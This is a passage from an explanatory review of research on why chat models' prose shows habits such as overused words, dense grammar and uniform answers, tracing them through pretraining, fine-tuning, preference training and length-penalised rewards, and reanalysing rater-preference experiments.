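Companies keep their training data secret, so Juzek and Ward could only search texts that a model had probably learned from. But a source they couldn't search would explain "delves" by simple averaging only if it used the word extremely often. If the word occurs once per million words in everything else, and the hidden source makes up 1% of the training data, about one in every 55 words of that source would have to be "delves" to raise the average to 183 per million.

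But models continue a text in a way that fits its context rather than averaging everything they have read, so a fairly small body of writing can influence them heavily if it resembles the request. The obvious candidate is the example answers used in SFT. A company might use only some thousands of them, but they are meant to set the style of every later answer. If the people who wrote them often used the word "delves", or if the company generated them with an older model that did, searching Wikipedia wouldn't reveal it. Juzek and Ward list this possibility and say they still suspect that training data influence word choice, despite their negative results.

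There is some evidence of copying at that stage. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compared text by many models with standard collections of human writing. The phrase "a testament to the", common in the models' English, doesn't occur in the British reference collection, where even "testament to" appears only seven times per million words. The study suggests that the cause is fine-tuning on text by other models, but that doesn't explain where the first model got the phrase.

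### Prose for tasks that a program can check

Some complaints about recent models differ from those about "delves". Wu and colleagues' review of public comment includes a September 2026 discussion in which participants criticised DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash for coined expressions, unusual syntax and convoluted prose, but praised several technical tasks it had completed. Users made a similar complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.2, calling its writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of the older GPT-4.5.

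Altman agreed with them at a developer event, held on the Monday before 29 January 2026 according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2's writing quality was "screwed up" by OpenAI* (2026). "I think we just screwed that up," he said, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that OpenAI had limited capacity and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, adding that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

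This admission could mean that training on code and mathematics damaged the writing, or that OpenAI's staff spent less time on improving it. Altman's wording fits the second explanation more closely, because he described a choice about effort and didn't name anything in the training that had made the prose worse.

#### Features that slow readers down

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, tested the first explanation. They began with features of English that earlier experiments had linked to slower or harder reading. The examples in the table come from the models they studied.

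| Feature | Example | Why it tends to slow readers |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | No word marks where the clause begins |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader expects a noun and has to reinterpret it |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that normally takes a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The subject and the verb don't fit at first sight |
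| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Long distance between related words | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | The reader must remember the subject until the verb arrives |
| Rare combinations of words | "verified red" | Words that are hard to predict take longer to read |

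People use all of these features, and none is a mistake. Clark and colleagues wanted to know whether models use them more than people do, and more than the content requires. They collected text from nine current or recent models: four versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model held ten casual conversations with a simulated user, completed five sessions of debugging real software, and wrote 70 persuasive essays. Five smaller open models did some of the same tasks.

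All nine models used more inanimate subjects with such verbs, and more rare word combinations, than human writers did. In conversation, most also put related words farther apart, used more strings of nouns, and left "that" out of more object clauses.

The first two findings compare the models with American schoolchildren, because the team had suitable human figures for those features only in the students' essays. The essays had scored 5 or 6 out of 6, but an adult journalist might write "the argument forgets" more readily than a good 14-year-old, so the comparison may make the models look more unusual than they are. The students' uncorrected spelling mistakes could have the opposite effect, because each one could create a rare word combination in the human writing. For conversation, the team used film and television subtitles, but screenwriters' dialogue differs from typed advice about renting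 a flat in many ways besides who wrote it.

#### Translating the text there and back

The second comparison needs no human texts. Clark and colleagues machine-translated every sentence into Japanese and back into English. The result has roughly the same meaning in different words. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model had used it where the content allowed another wording.

For almost all nine models, in all three settings, the originals had more rare word combinations than the translations. They also mostly had more nouns used as verbs, more inanimate subjects, and more object clauses without "that", but fewer object clauses with it, which suggests that the models were leaving out a word they could have kept. Strings of nouns and distances between related words shrank in translation for chat and coding but hardly changed for the essays.

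Machine translation favours common wording, so any distinctive writer's prose would become plainer after translation. But text from Meta's Llama models, which are among the smaller ones tested, changed little, so translation alone doesn't produce the effect in every text. The version of Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, that reasons at length before answering resembled the nine large models, while the ordinary chat version changed much less. This is the study's best hint that training for reasoning is involved, although the two versions may also differ in other parts of their training.

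Newer models aren't always harder to read by these measures. Claude Opus 5.5 scored as easier to read than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of those the intervals didn't overlap. Wu and colleagues report that Anthropic used the release page for Opus 5.5 to respond to complaints about opaque phrasing and jargon. Opus 5.5 was also the stronger model, so the improvement suggests that a more capable model doesn't have to write denser prose.

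Clark and colleagues compared only features of the text. They didn't ask anyone to read the answers, so they didn't measure how much longer reading took or how often people misunderstood. "The job you hate" has at most two of the listed features and is easy to understand. Readers are more likely to have trouble when one sentence has many of these features, as in the paper's parody of a model, a sentence that is "quietly eating its own reader-patience budget".

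### What a length penalty does to grammar

Clark and colleagues suspect that models write this way because training rewards a correct answer and puts pressure on length, with nobody checking whether the explanation is easy to follow. They couldn't retrain a commercial model, so they tested the idea on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The model's task was to turn a structured description of an event into a sentence. A program checked the result, and the reward for sentence y was

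R(y) = c(y) f(y) − λ|y|

Here c is 1 if the content is correct and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if the format is correct and 0 otherwise, and |y| is the length in tokens. The penalty for each token is λ. At λ = 0.1, each extra token reduces the reward by a tenth of what the model gets for a correct sentence.

Many of the events could be expressed in two ways, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew *that* the answer was wrong". Both are correct, so they earn the same reward apart from the price of "that". With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy satisfies

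π*(short) / π*(long) = π₀(short) / π₀(long) × e^(λΔ/β)

where Δ is the difference in length. This is the same formula that turned a 70% preference for coffee into near-unanimity, with a token's price in place of the raters' opinion. At β = 0.04, if the starting model uses the two versions equally often and they differ by one token, the short one should end up with 56% of the uses at λ = 0.01, 68% at λ = 0.03 and 92% at λ = 0.1.

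In the experiment, the model left out "that" more often as the length penalty increased. The change was gradual with the KL penalty, but without it the model left out "that" more than 98% of the time at every length penalty above zero. It therefore dropped the word almost regardless of context, whereas people are more likely to include it when what comes next is hard to predict.

The model also began to drop "that" after "sure" and "so", constructions that training hadn't covered. Of four unrelated choices that the team tested, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only without the KL penalty.

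When the team removed both the length penalty and the KL penalty, nothing in the reward distinguished the two versions, and nothing held the model near its starting point. The share of short versions then ended up anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on the random seed. So training on checkable answers can produce a strong habit of style in two ways. A length penalty pushes every run in the same direction, which could make different companies' models alike. When both versions earn the same reward, each run can settle on a habit by chance, which could give each company's model its own peculiarities.

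It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial models. The experiment used a tiny model, a narrow task and an explicit penalty per token, and companies rarely say whether they use such a penalty or how large it is. It also tested only choices between a shorter and a longer version of the same sentence. Several features in the larger study don't save words. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote, "A song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy into a calendar item," which is longer than a plain version would be. That sentence looks more like an attempt at liveliness, which raters or a reward for personality could have encouraged.

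Even so, the experiment shows that the argument about training feedback doesn't depend on raters. The feedback came from a program, and the reward contained a small difference unrelated to what readers want. Training turned that difference into a near-universal habit.

### Does reasoning leak into answers?

Models trained on checkable tasks usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can be very strange. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes an example from OpenAI's o3: "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions." Repeating "disclaim" doesn't save tokens, and one participant attributes such phrases to drift, because nothing in training had rewarded o3 for reasoning in a humanlike style.

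Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, has suggested that the language of this reasoning leaks into the answers that users see. This is a conjecture, and no experiment has yet isolated the effect in a commercial model. It is at least possible in principle because, as the programmer Armin Ronacher explains, the model writes its reasoning and answer as one stretch of text, with only a marker between them. A change that makes the reasoning terser could therefore make the answer terser too.

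Some models' reasoning reads very differently from their answers. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then wrote coherent answers. Claude models reasoned more legibly. If the style of the reasoning simply carried over into the answers, R1's answers should have been among the strangest. A weaker form of the conjecture is still possible, since a coherent answer can still have too many nouns in a row.

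One way to test this would be to ask the same model the same questions at different levels of reasoning effort and compare the prose of its answers. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* says that choosing more effort shouldn't feel like switching to a model "with its own tone or style". That describes OpenAI's goal, so it doesn't show how much the style had differed between effort levels.

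### Wordy prose and dense prose

People who complain about AI writing often have opposite faults in mind, wordiness and density. Wordy answers open with praise for the question, restate it, use a list where one sentence would do, and end with an offer of further help. Dense answers leave out connecting words, pack nouns together and use unexplained terms. An answer can have both faults if it is long and every sentence is hard to read.

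The two faults probably have different causes. Human-feedback training has tended to reward longer answers, as Clark and colleagues point out, so it is an unlikely source of compression. Penalizing a model for using more tokens would not encourage it to flatter anyone. The timing also points to separate causes, since ChatGPT-3.5 overused "delves" before companies released models trained to reason at length. Programs that check sums or software also would not reward a model for writing about a lighthouse keeper named Elias.

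Treating the faults as a single problem can make matters worse. A developer who hears that answers are too long may increase the training penalty on each token, and the model can respond by cutting useful words such as "that" along with the compliments. Wu and colleagues draw a similar lesson from a user who found GPT-6 Astra's prose denser than that of earlier models. They suggest that shortening answers and making them readable may need different remedies. The two aims can be met together, though. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes a model that writes more clearly than its predecessor and typically needs far fewer tokens for the same work. Those tokens include reasoning as well as answers, so the saving may not have come from shorter answers.

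Jargon could come from either kind of training, or from both in turn. If a model picked it up while training on code, reward models like the ones Bharadwaj and colleagues tested would do little to correct it, because jargon had almost no effect on the scores they gave.

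## The first test: at which stage of training the style appears

The explanations differ on when a model should pick up its habits. If the habits come from ordinary documents, the base model should already have them. If the model copies them from example answers, they should appear after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If they come from feedback, they should appear after preference training, and if they come from checkable tasks, they should appear when the model trains on verifiable rewards. The test can't distinguish a style that people choose from one that the reward favours by accident, because both would come from preference data.

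To run the test, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the same model saved after each stage of training. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't release these, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

### Words and grammar before and after tuning

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the Base version of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B with the Instruct version, which Meta had tuned to follow requests. They gave both models the first half of each of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. Each model wrote over two million words.

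"Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct, but the Base figure represents only one or two occurrences, so the exact ratio is unreliable. The evidence is firmer for the verb "underscore", which rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of those significantly more often than the scientists had in the real second halves of the abstracts. Base may already have overused some of these words slightly, but tuning clearly increased the overuse.

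Some of the 814 words have nothing to do with style. "Radar" is on the list because several abstracts were about radar, and Instruct stayed on topic while Base did not. But the list also includes 28 of the 32 words that earlier studies had identified as typical of chat models.

In an older, less direct test, Juzek and Ward ran the Base and Chat versions of Llama 2 over the human abstracts and ChatGPT-3.5 versions in which they had counted overused words. They measured per-word entropy, or how uncertain each model was about the next word. For Base, entropy was almost equal on the two sets, at 1.616 for the human abstracts and 1.633 for ChatGPT's. For Chat, it was 1.051 and 0.886, so tuning had made ChatGPT's prose easier to predict than the scientists'.

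That fits the idea that tuning moves different companies' models towards a common style. But Juzek and Ward acknowledge that the difference could come from any feature of ChatGPT's prose, not just the overused words. Low entropy also doesn't mean that a model gave a high probability to the word that came next. A model that puts almost all its probability on "examines" has low entropy even if the text says "delves".

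Grammar changes with tuning too. Reinhart and colleagues (2025) gave six models 500 words of human text and asked for the next 500, according to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025). The tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "leaving the harbour quiet", two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations, such as "implementation" for "implement", 1.5 to 2 times as often. Llama's base models were closer to human writing. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found both patterns in several kinds of writing, except in fiction by Qwen models.

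Mahapatra (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*. Mahapatra counted 24 features in text from four base models and their tuned versions, and compared the rates with those in a sample of mostly human text. The base and tuned models did not differ significantly in any of the four pairs, and the model that most overused "delve into" was a base model, Llama 3.1 8B.

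The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the versions are alike. In three of the four pairs, average overuse was more than twice as high in the tuned model. In one pair it rose from 8 to 105 times the normal rate, but even that increase wasn't significant, because a few features with very high ratios dominated the averages. The result for "delve into" deserves more attention. A base model trained on recent web pages may have learned from a lot of ChatGPT's writing, so its habits didn't necessarily begin with people.

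Tuning can either strengthen a habit or remove it. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words before tuning and none afterwards, though the first figure is based on about four dashes.

### What "Instruct" includes

Juzek and Ward attribute Llama's new vocabulary mainly to human feedback, because they know of no evidence that the other differences between Base and Instruct cause overuse. But those differences are substantial. Meta had also put Instruct through SFT, trained it to use software tools and added safety measures. A comparison of Base with Instruct measures the effect of the whole package. (Their experiment with human participants is separate evidence.)

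Text written by other models makes it harder to separate the effects of different training stages, because a model can copy a habit that began in another model's training. Suppose a company trains a base model on answers written by GPT-4, without any preference training. The new model will use some of the words GPT-4 uses often, and use them much more than its base does, although no rater has judged its answers. But GPT-4 had been through preference training, so human feedback could still have created the habit that the new model copied.

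Since preference labels often come from models too, a habit that grows during DPO needn't reflect any human rater's taste.

### Following a tic from stage to stage

The clearest stage-by-stage evidence for a tic concerns the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y". Peng and colleagues gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 checkpoints from five families of open models. The construction became more common after SFT in all five families. In the two families that also had DPO checkpoints, Tülu 3 and OLMo-2, it became even more common after DPO.

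In the public preference data for those two families, preferred answers were also more likely than rejected ones to contain the construction, by 14.7% for Tülu 3 and 26.5% for OLMo-2. If the construction is rare, an answer with it was preferred to one without it about 53% of the time in the first dataset and 56% in the second. The RLHF and DPO objectives can turn preferences of that size into strong habits.

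In these models, however, the construction never became common. Ten of the 12 checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in the human reference texts and 2.4 to 8.7 in five commercial models. Whatever pushes commercial models well past the human rate seems to be weak or missing in the open ones. It could be heavier preference training, or SFT on answers from a model that already overused the construction. Peng and colleagues also point out that they only observed the checkpoints and didn't retrain a model with one part of the training changed.

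For the lighthouse stories, researchers can search the training data, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its Olmo 3 models. Hamilton and Mimno picked out 11 stock words, including "Elias", "Elara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", and 88.3% of the stories they generated contained at least one of them. "Elias" occurs 4 times per million words in the fiction among Olmo 3's pretraining documents, 52.7 times per million in the stories used in later training, and 2,428 times per million in the model-written stories.

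The stock words are also more common in the data for the later stages:

| Stage of Olmo 3's training | Stories in the data | Share with a stock word |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO (preferred answers only) | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

These figures make ordinary documents an unlikely source for Elias, but they don't show whether SFT or DPO made him so common. DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred ones. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected stories, there would be no difference in their frequency to make DPO favour them.

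The low share in the SFT data is also weaker evidence than it looks. Most of those stories came from real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and many were fan fiction, in which the characters already have names. A request for "a story" lets the model choose the name. A model that imitated its examples perfectly might therefore use "Elias" far more often in reply to that request than the name appears in the data as a whole. Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints are public, so someone could test this by asking each for a few thousand stories.

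*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined quirks that Tülu 3 had learned from its SFT data and followed them through later checkpoints. DPO and training on verifiable rewards strengthened some and weakened others, in no clear pattern, but generally didn't remove them. A habit that is present after preference training can therefore have started before it.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Homogeneity is easier to track across the training stages, because the base model serves as the baseline. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied three lines of Olmo 3 models that share a 7-billion-parameter base model.

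- The Think line learned to reason before answering, through SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards followed.
- The Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint. It then had SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models, followed by its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
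- The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO.

Each model answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks that included summaries, stories, mathematics and code. The main measure is the average distance between the answers' embeddings, so it is zero when all 16 mean the same thing. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

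| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of diversity happened at SFT. Karouzos and colleagues place the Instruct line's sharpest fall at DPO, which removed 23 points. But Instruct was already down to 62% of the base model's diversity before DPO began. It had started from the Think checkpoint, which stood at 38%, so its own SFT had raised diversity.

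That rise is good evidence for imitation. The training method was the same both times, but examples from two models made the answers less varied, and a broader collection made them more varied again. According to the paper, some of the recovery may come from retraining a model whose answers had come to vary very little.

DPO had little left to remove from the Think line, which may be why it did more damage to Instruct. But this isn't direct evidence about human raters, because the preference pairs came partly from GPT's judgements and partly from Delta Learning, which pairs answers from a stronger and a weaker model.

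#### What the measures count

A second measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct answers the 16 amount to. It starts from a table of the similarities between every pair of answers, divides it by the number of answers and finds its eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to 1. The score is

exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so they count as about 1.4 answers. For stories, the base model's 16 attempts counted as 6.9 answers, and the finished Think and Instruct models' attempts counted as about 2.6.

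The Think line's stories became more varied in wording as they became more alike in meaning. A measure of how many different word sequences appear in them rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20. These results therefore show when the content of the answers became alike, but can't show when a model acquired its favourite phrases.

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers, which can differ in many ways. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and the finished Think model 93%. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures diversity only among valid answers for this reason. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 57 to 64% of the loss remained on the mathematics tasks, but less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems.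 No such check exists for stories, where most of the variety would have been worth keeping.

#### Does reinforcement learning keep answers varied?

The RL-Zero models kept a median of 94% of the base model's diversity, but this is only weak evidence that verifiable rewards don't narrow a model's writing, because most of the training didn't reward them for writing differently. Their stories were also about as good as the base model's. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, chose them over the base model's only about half the time, compared with over 97% of the time for the finished Think and Instruct models' stories.

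Verifiable rewards reduced diversity more on tasks that resembled the training. The models rewarded for working code kept about 90% of their diversity on code, while those trained with more general rewards kept all of it. The largest effect was in the Instruct line on GSM8K, where DPO had slightly increased diversity but the final round of reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity. No other stage except SFT removed as much on any task. Karouzos and colleagues think the reward concentrated the model on its most reliable way of solving each problem.

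Writing out their reasoning before each answer didn't cause the Think models' sameness. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, the models became less accurate, but their answers were no more varied on most tasks. Stories were a small exception.

### Other families of models

Older work put most of the blame on preference training. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that SFT reduced diversity less than RLHF did, according to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024). Mozo Quesada and colleagues go further, citing Liu's *The Alignment Tax* (2026) for the claim that SFT preserves diversity while DPO reduces it.

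Liu's figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The study compared a Mistral base model, its SFT version and Zephyr, which adds DPO. It sampled ten answers from each model to each of 200 questions and grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's ten answers never all fell into one group. The SFT model's did on three questions (1.5%) and Zephyr's on eight (4.0%), and Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause. But those counts are small. The average number of groups is a better guide because it uses all the questions, and it fell by almost the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 to 8.01.

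Liu found the largest effect in Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, where the share of questions with a single group rose from 1% in the base model to 28.5% in the tuned one. Alibaba published no SFT checkpoint, so nobody can tell how much of that increase came from each stage. In Tülu 3, SFT slightly reduced the number of groups, and DPO with verifiable rewards restored most of the lost groups.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways a model could continue at each step of an answer. The table includes its results for OLMo-2 alongside the others. The measures differ, so the sizes can be compared only within a row.

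| Model | What the study measured | Loss at SFT | Loss at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | Distance in meaning | 62% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Distance in meaning | 38% | 23% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Branching factor | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo-2 13B | Branching factor | 14.9% | 25.6% |
| Zephyr | Groups among ten answers | 7% | 7% |
| Tülu 3 | Groups among ten answers | 5% | 3% gain (with verifiable rewards) |

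SFT had at least as large an effect as DPO in every row except OLMo-2 13B. In a smaller model from the same family, SFT had about twice the effect of DPO, so which stage has the larger effect can change with a model's size. Using RLHF instead of DPO may not matter much. In a separate set of story-writing models in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, SFT caused the largest drop, and DPO and RLHF then caused similar further drops.

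Preference training doesn't always make a model's answers less varied. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) continued training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and counted answers that differed in ways that mattered for the task. The number held steady and sometimes rose. But Meta had already tuned that model, so, like Olmo 3 Think, it may have had little variety left to lose.

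### Which explanations survive

The documents used to train the base model can't be the main source of the name Elias, the word "nuanced" or the sameness of the answers, since all of these were rare or much weaker before tuning. The documents may still be the source of weak tendencies that later training strengthens.

Imitation has a larger effect than supporters of the feedback theory usually allow. SFT alone made Olmo 3's answers much more alike, and it made the Mandarin "not X but Y" construction more common in all five model families. But Olmo 3 was imitating other companies' chat models, whose answers may have become alike through preference training. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need SFT examples written by people who had never used a chat model, and such examples are now hard to find.

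The evidence still supports the view that feedback amplifies the style. DPO made the Mandarin construction more common in both model families where this could be checked, and it usually reduced variety further. Because models supplied many of the preference labels, these results support the mathematics of amplification more than any claim about human taste. Verifiable rewards seem to have a local effect, strong on arithmetic and weak on stories. However, none of these comparisons measured the dense prose that users complain about in recent models.

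Companies could already find the stage at which their commercial models pick up a habit by counting how often it appears after each stage of training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system whose developers track emojis and phrases such as "I feel like" after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, to see whether any one stage causes a jump. Similar counts for ChatGPT or Claude would show at which stage "not X but Y" becomes more common than in human writing.

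## The second test: whether raters and readers want the same thing

If preference training gave chat models habits that users never asked for, raters and readers should want different things, or neither group should care about the habits that training rewards. If people instead choose the style and tire of it later, raters and readers should agree whenever they compare a single pair of answers. A proper test needs both groups to judge the same texts, and researchers have rarely had judgments from both.

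### Do raters prefer the overused words?

In a first experiment in 2024, Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write two short abstracts for each of a set of biomedical papers. One had to contain at least three of the 21 words they had found it overusing, and the other could contain none. They then asked 201 people in India, hired through the research website Prolific, which abstract they preferred. The 607 usable ratings leaned slightly towards the abstracts without the words, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about 17% of the time.

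While preparing the texts, Juzek and Ward noticed that ChatGPT often put "delve" in the first sentence. In the 15 of 30 pairs where it did so, participants chose the abstract without the overused words about 58% of the time. In the other 15, they chose the abstract with those words about 52% of the time, which is no real evidence of a preference. Juzek and Ward suspect that participants had learned to be wary of "delve", but they treat the split as exploratory because they had planned to analyse all 30 pairs together. They also criticise their own method, because forcing a model to use "surpasses" where it doesn't fit the study will produce a worse abstract.

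Their second experiment, in 2025, avoided that problem. The Instruct version of Llama 3.2-3B wrote 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, with no instructions about vocabulary. Juzek and Ward discarded any that contained one of the 21 notorious words. They scored each remaining abstract by how much it used words that Instruct uses more than the Base version does, giving more weight to words with larger increases. For 30 of the keyword sets, they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one of about the same length.

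To imitate raters, they recruited 400 people from poorer countries where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Of the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of the suspected words. The earlier worked example uses this figure for em dashes.

### How much weight 52.4% can bear

Juzek and Ward call the preference highly significant, based on two tests. The first, a chi-square test, treats the 4,039 ratings as independent. But the ratings cover only 30 pairs of abstracts, each rated by about 135 people. If one abstract reads better than its partner for some unrelated reason, all 135 people see the same advantage, and asking more people about that pair won't remove it.

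The second test, a mixed model, can deal with this, because it estimates how much pairs and participants vary and widens the uncertainty to match. The paper reports a z-score of 33.2, meaning that the estimate is 33.2 times its standard error. However, that score compares the estimate with zero. It shows only that people sometimes chose the abstract with more suspected words, and a fair coin would have scored about 32. The comparison that matters is with one half. The standard error is 0.524 / 33.2, or about 0.0158, so by our calculation

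z = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 ≈ 1.5

| Test | Share it compares with 52.4% | Result | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, as published | 50% | χ² = 9.4 | 0.002 |
| Mixed model, as published | 0% | z = 33.2 | below 0.001 |
| Mixed model, our calculation | 50% | z ≈ 1.5 | about 0.13 |

The p-value is 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49.3% to 55.5%, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight dislike of the words to a clear preference for them. The 4,039 ratings carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

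Even this may understate the uncertainty. The paper reports a variance of 0.104 among participants. With 213 participants left, that variation alone would produce a standard error of about 0.022, so the model's standard error of 0.0158 doesn't seem to account for all of the variation.

The best single estimate is still 52.4%, and none of this shows that raters are indifferent to the words. But the experiment doesn't establish the slight preference that the amplification argument starts from, and small differences in that preference can greatly change how often a feature appears after training. If a feature appears in 5% of the starting model's answers and β is 0.1, ideal training would reduce it to 3.8% of answers if raters chose answers with the feature 49.3% of the time, and raise it to 32% if they chose them 55.5% of the time. The abstracts in each pair also differed in many words, so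 the preference for any single word is probably smaller than the preference for the whole abstract.

Participants chose the abstract with more suspected words in 46.6% of ratings for pairs containing "nuanced", and in 54.5% for the other pairs. (These averages imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word.) "Nuanced" had risen more than any other word between Base and Instruct, so the two abstracts in those pairs differed much more in score. This complicates the result further, because the abstracts with the most suspect vocabulary by the experiment's own measure were chosen least often.

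Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" stood out to participants as "delve" had. If they had excluded that word in advance, the remaining pairs would probably have passed the stricter test. But they noticed the pattern only after seeing the data, and a different word might have divided the pairs as clearly by chance. A repeat of the experiment would need more pairs rather than more people. With the same number of ratings per pair, roughly a hundred pairs would give it a good chance of detecting a preference this small.

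Both experiments have a timing problem. Someone judging ChatGPT's answers in 2022 had no reason to distrust "delve" or "nuanced", but participants in 2024 and 2025 may have read jokes about these words. The experiments provide some evidence about the feedback raters give now, but it may no longer be possible to measure the taste that shaped ChatGPT-3.5.

Both experiments also lacked a comparison group of ordinary users. Juzek and Ward conclude that models' word choices match the preferences of raters but may not satisfy consumers. They tested only the claim about raters. Users shown the same 30 pairs might have made the same choices.

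### Who the raters are and how they work

Supposing that raters do like these words, Juzek and Ward consider several reasons why they might.

One is age. Raters tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were becoming more common before chat models arrived. The models may therefore have picked up a younger generation's vocabulary and spread it faster than it would have spread on its own. That would explain complaints from older readers, but it would explain a difference between raters and users in general only if users are older than raters. Neither experiment compared age groups.

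Raters and readers may also differ by region. Companies often hire raters in Africa and Asia, while most of the published criticism of "delve" comes from Europe and North America. But Juzek and Ward's search of regional collections of English, described earlier, found no variety in which the words were especially common. Raters might still value formal vocabulary for reasons other than dialect, such as schooling that rewarded it.

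Haste seems the most likely reason for raters and readers to want different things. A rater with a few minutes to judge two long answers on an unfamiliar subject can't check the facts, but can see at once which answer sounds more learned, and so takes words like "intricate" and "underscores" as signs of quality. A reader who needs the answer has to understand it and perhaps act on it, so impressive wording helps less. Juzek and Ward point to reports that raters are often underpaid, stressed and short of time, and to earlier work in which evaluators put style before content.

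Juzek and Ward's experiment was poorly suited to detecting this effect because they removed the people who hurried. They excluded 187 of the 400 participants (46.8%), 158 of them for failing attention checks. They also dropped ratings made in less than 40% of the minimum time needed to read the text, or roughly 15 seconds for a pair of abstracts. Excluding careless participants is normal practice, and they cite studies with similar rates. But if hurried raters use fancy words as a shortcut, the exclusions removed some of the people most likely to show the effect. The excluded ratings could still be informative, because random clicking would give a result near 50%, while skimming for impressive words would push it higher.

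Pay differed too. Participants earned an average of $15 an hour, and Juzek and Ward say they couldn't ethically reproduce the conditions in which many raters work. A less troubling experiment would give well-paid people either ten seconds or two minutes per pair, assigned at random, to see whether the extra time changed their choices.

### What trained writers object to

Professional writers dislike much of the style. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 people with training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B had written the paragraphs, with instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language. The writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. They most often objected to awkward wording (28% of edits), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary explanation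 (18%) and clichés (17%).

Many of the edits made the prose plainer. For example, one writer changed a model's description of days that "stretched like endless corridors" to say that the days blurred together. The word "unspoken" occurred in about 15% of the models' paragraphs and was far rarer in the human paragraphs on which the tasks were based. After adjustment for some writers marking much more harshly than others, the models' fiction averaged 4.5 out of 10 and their non-fiction a little over 5. The three models scored about equally well.

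Twelve of the writers then ranked different versions of 200 paragraphs without knowing where each version came from. They put the professionally edited version first 65% of the time and the unedited AI version last 60% of the time. The version edited by the model usually came between them. Nobody ranked a paragraph they had seen before. But all twelve had spent hours marking the same seven kinds of fault, so they were unusually likely to notice when those faults were gone.

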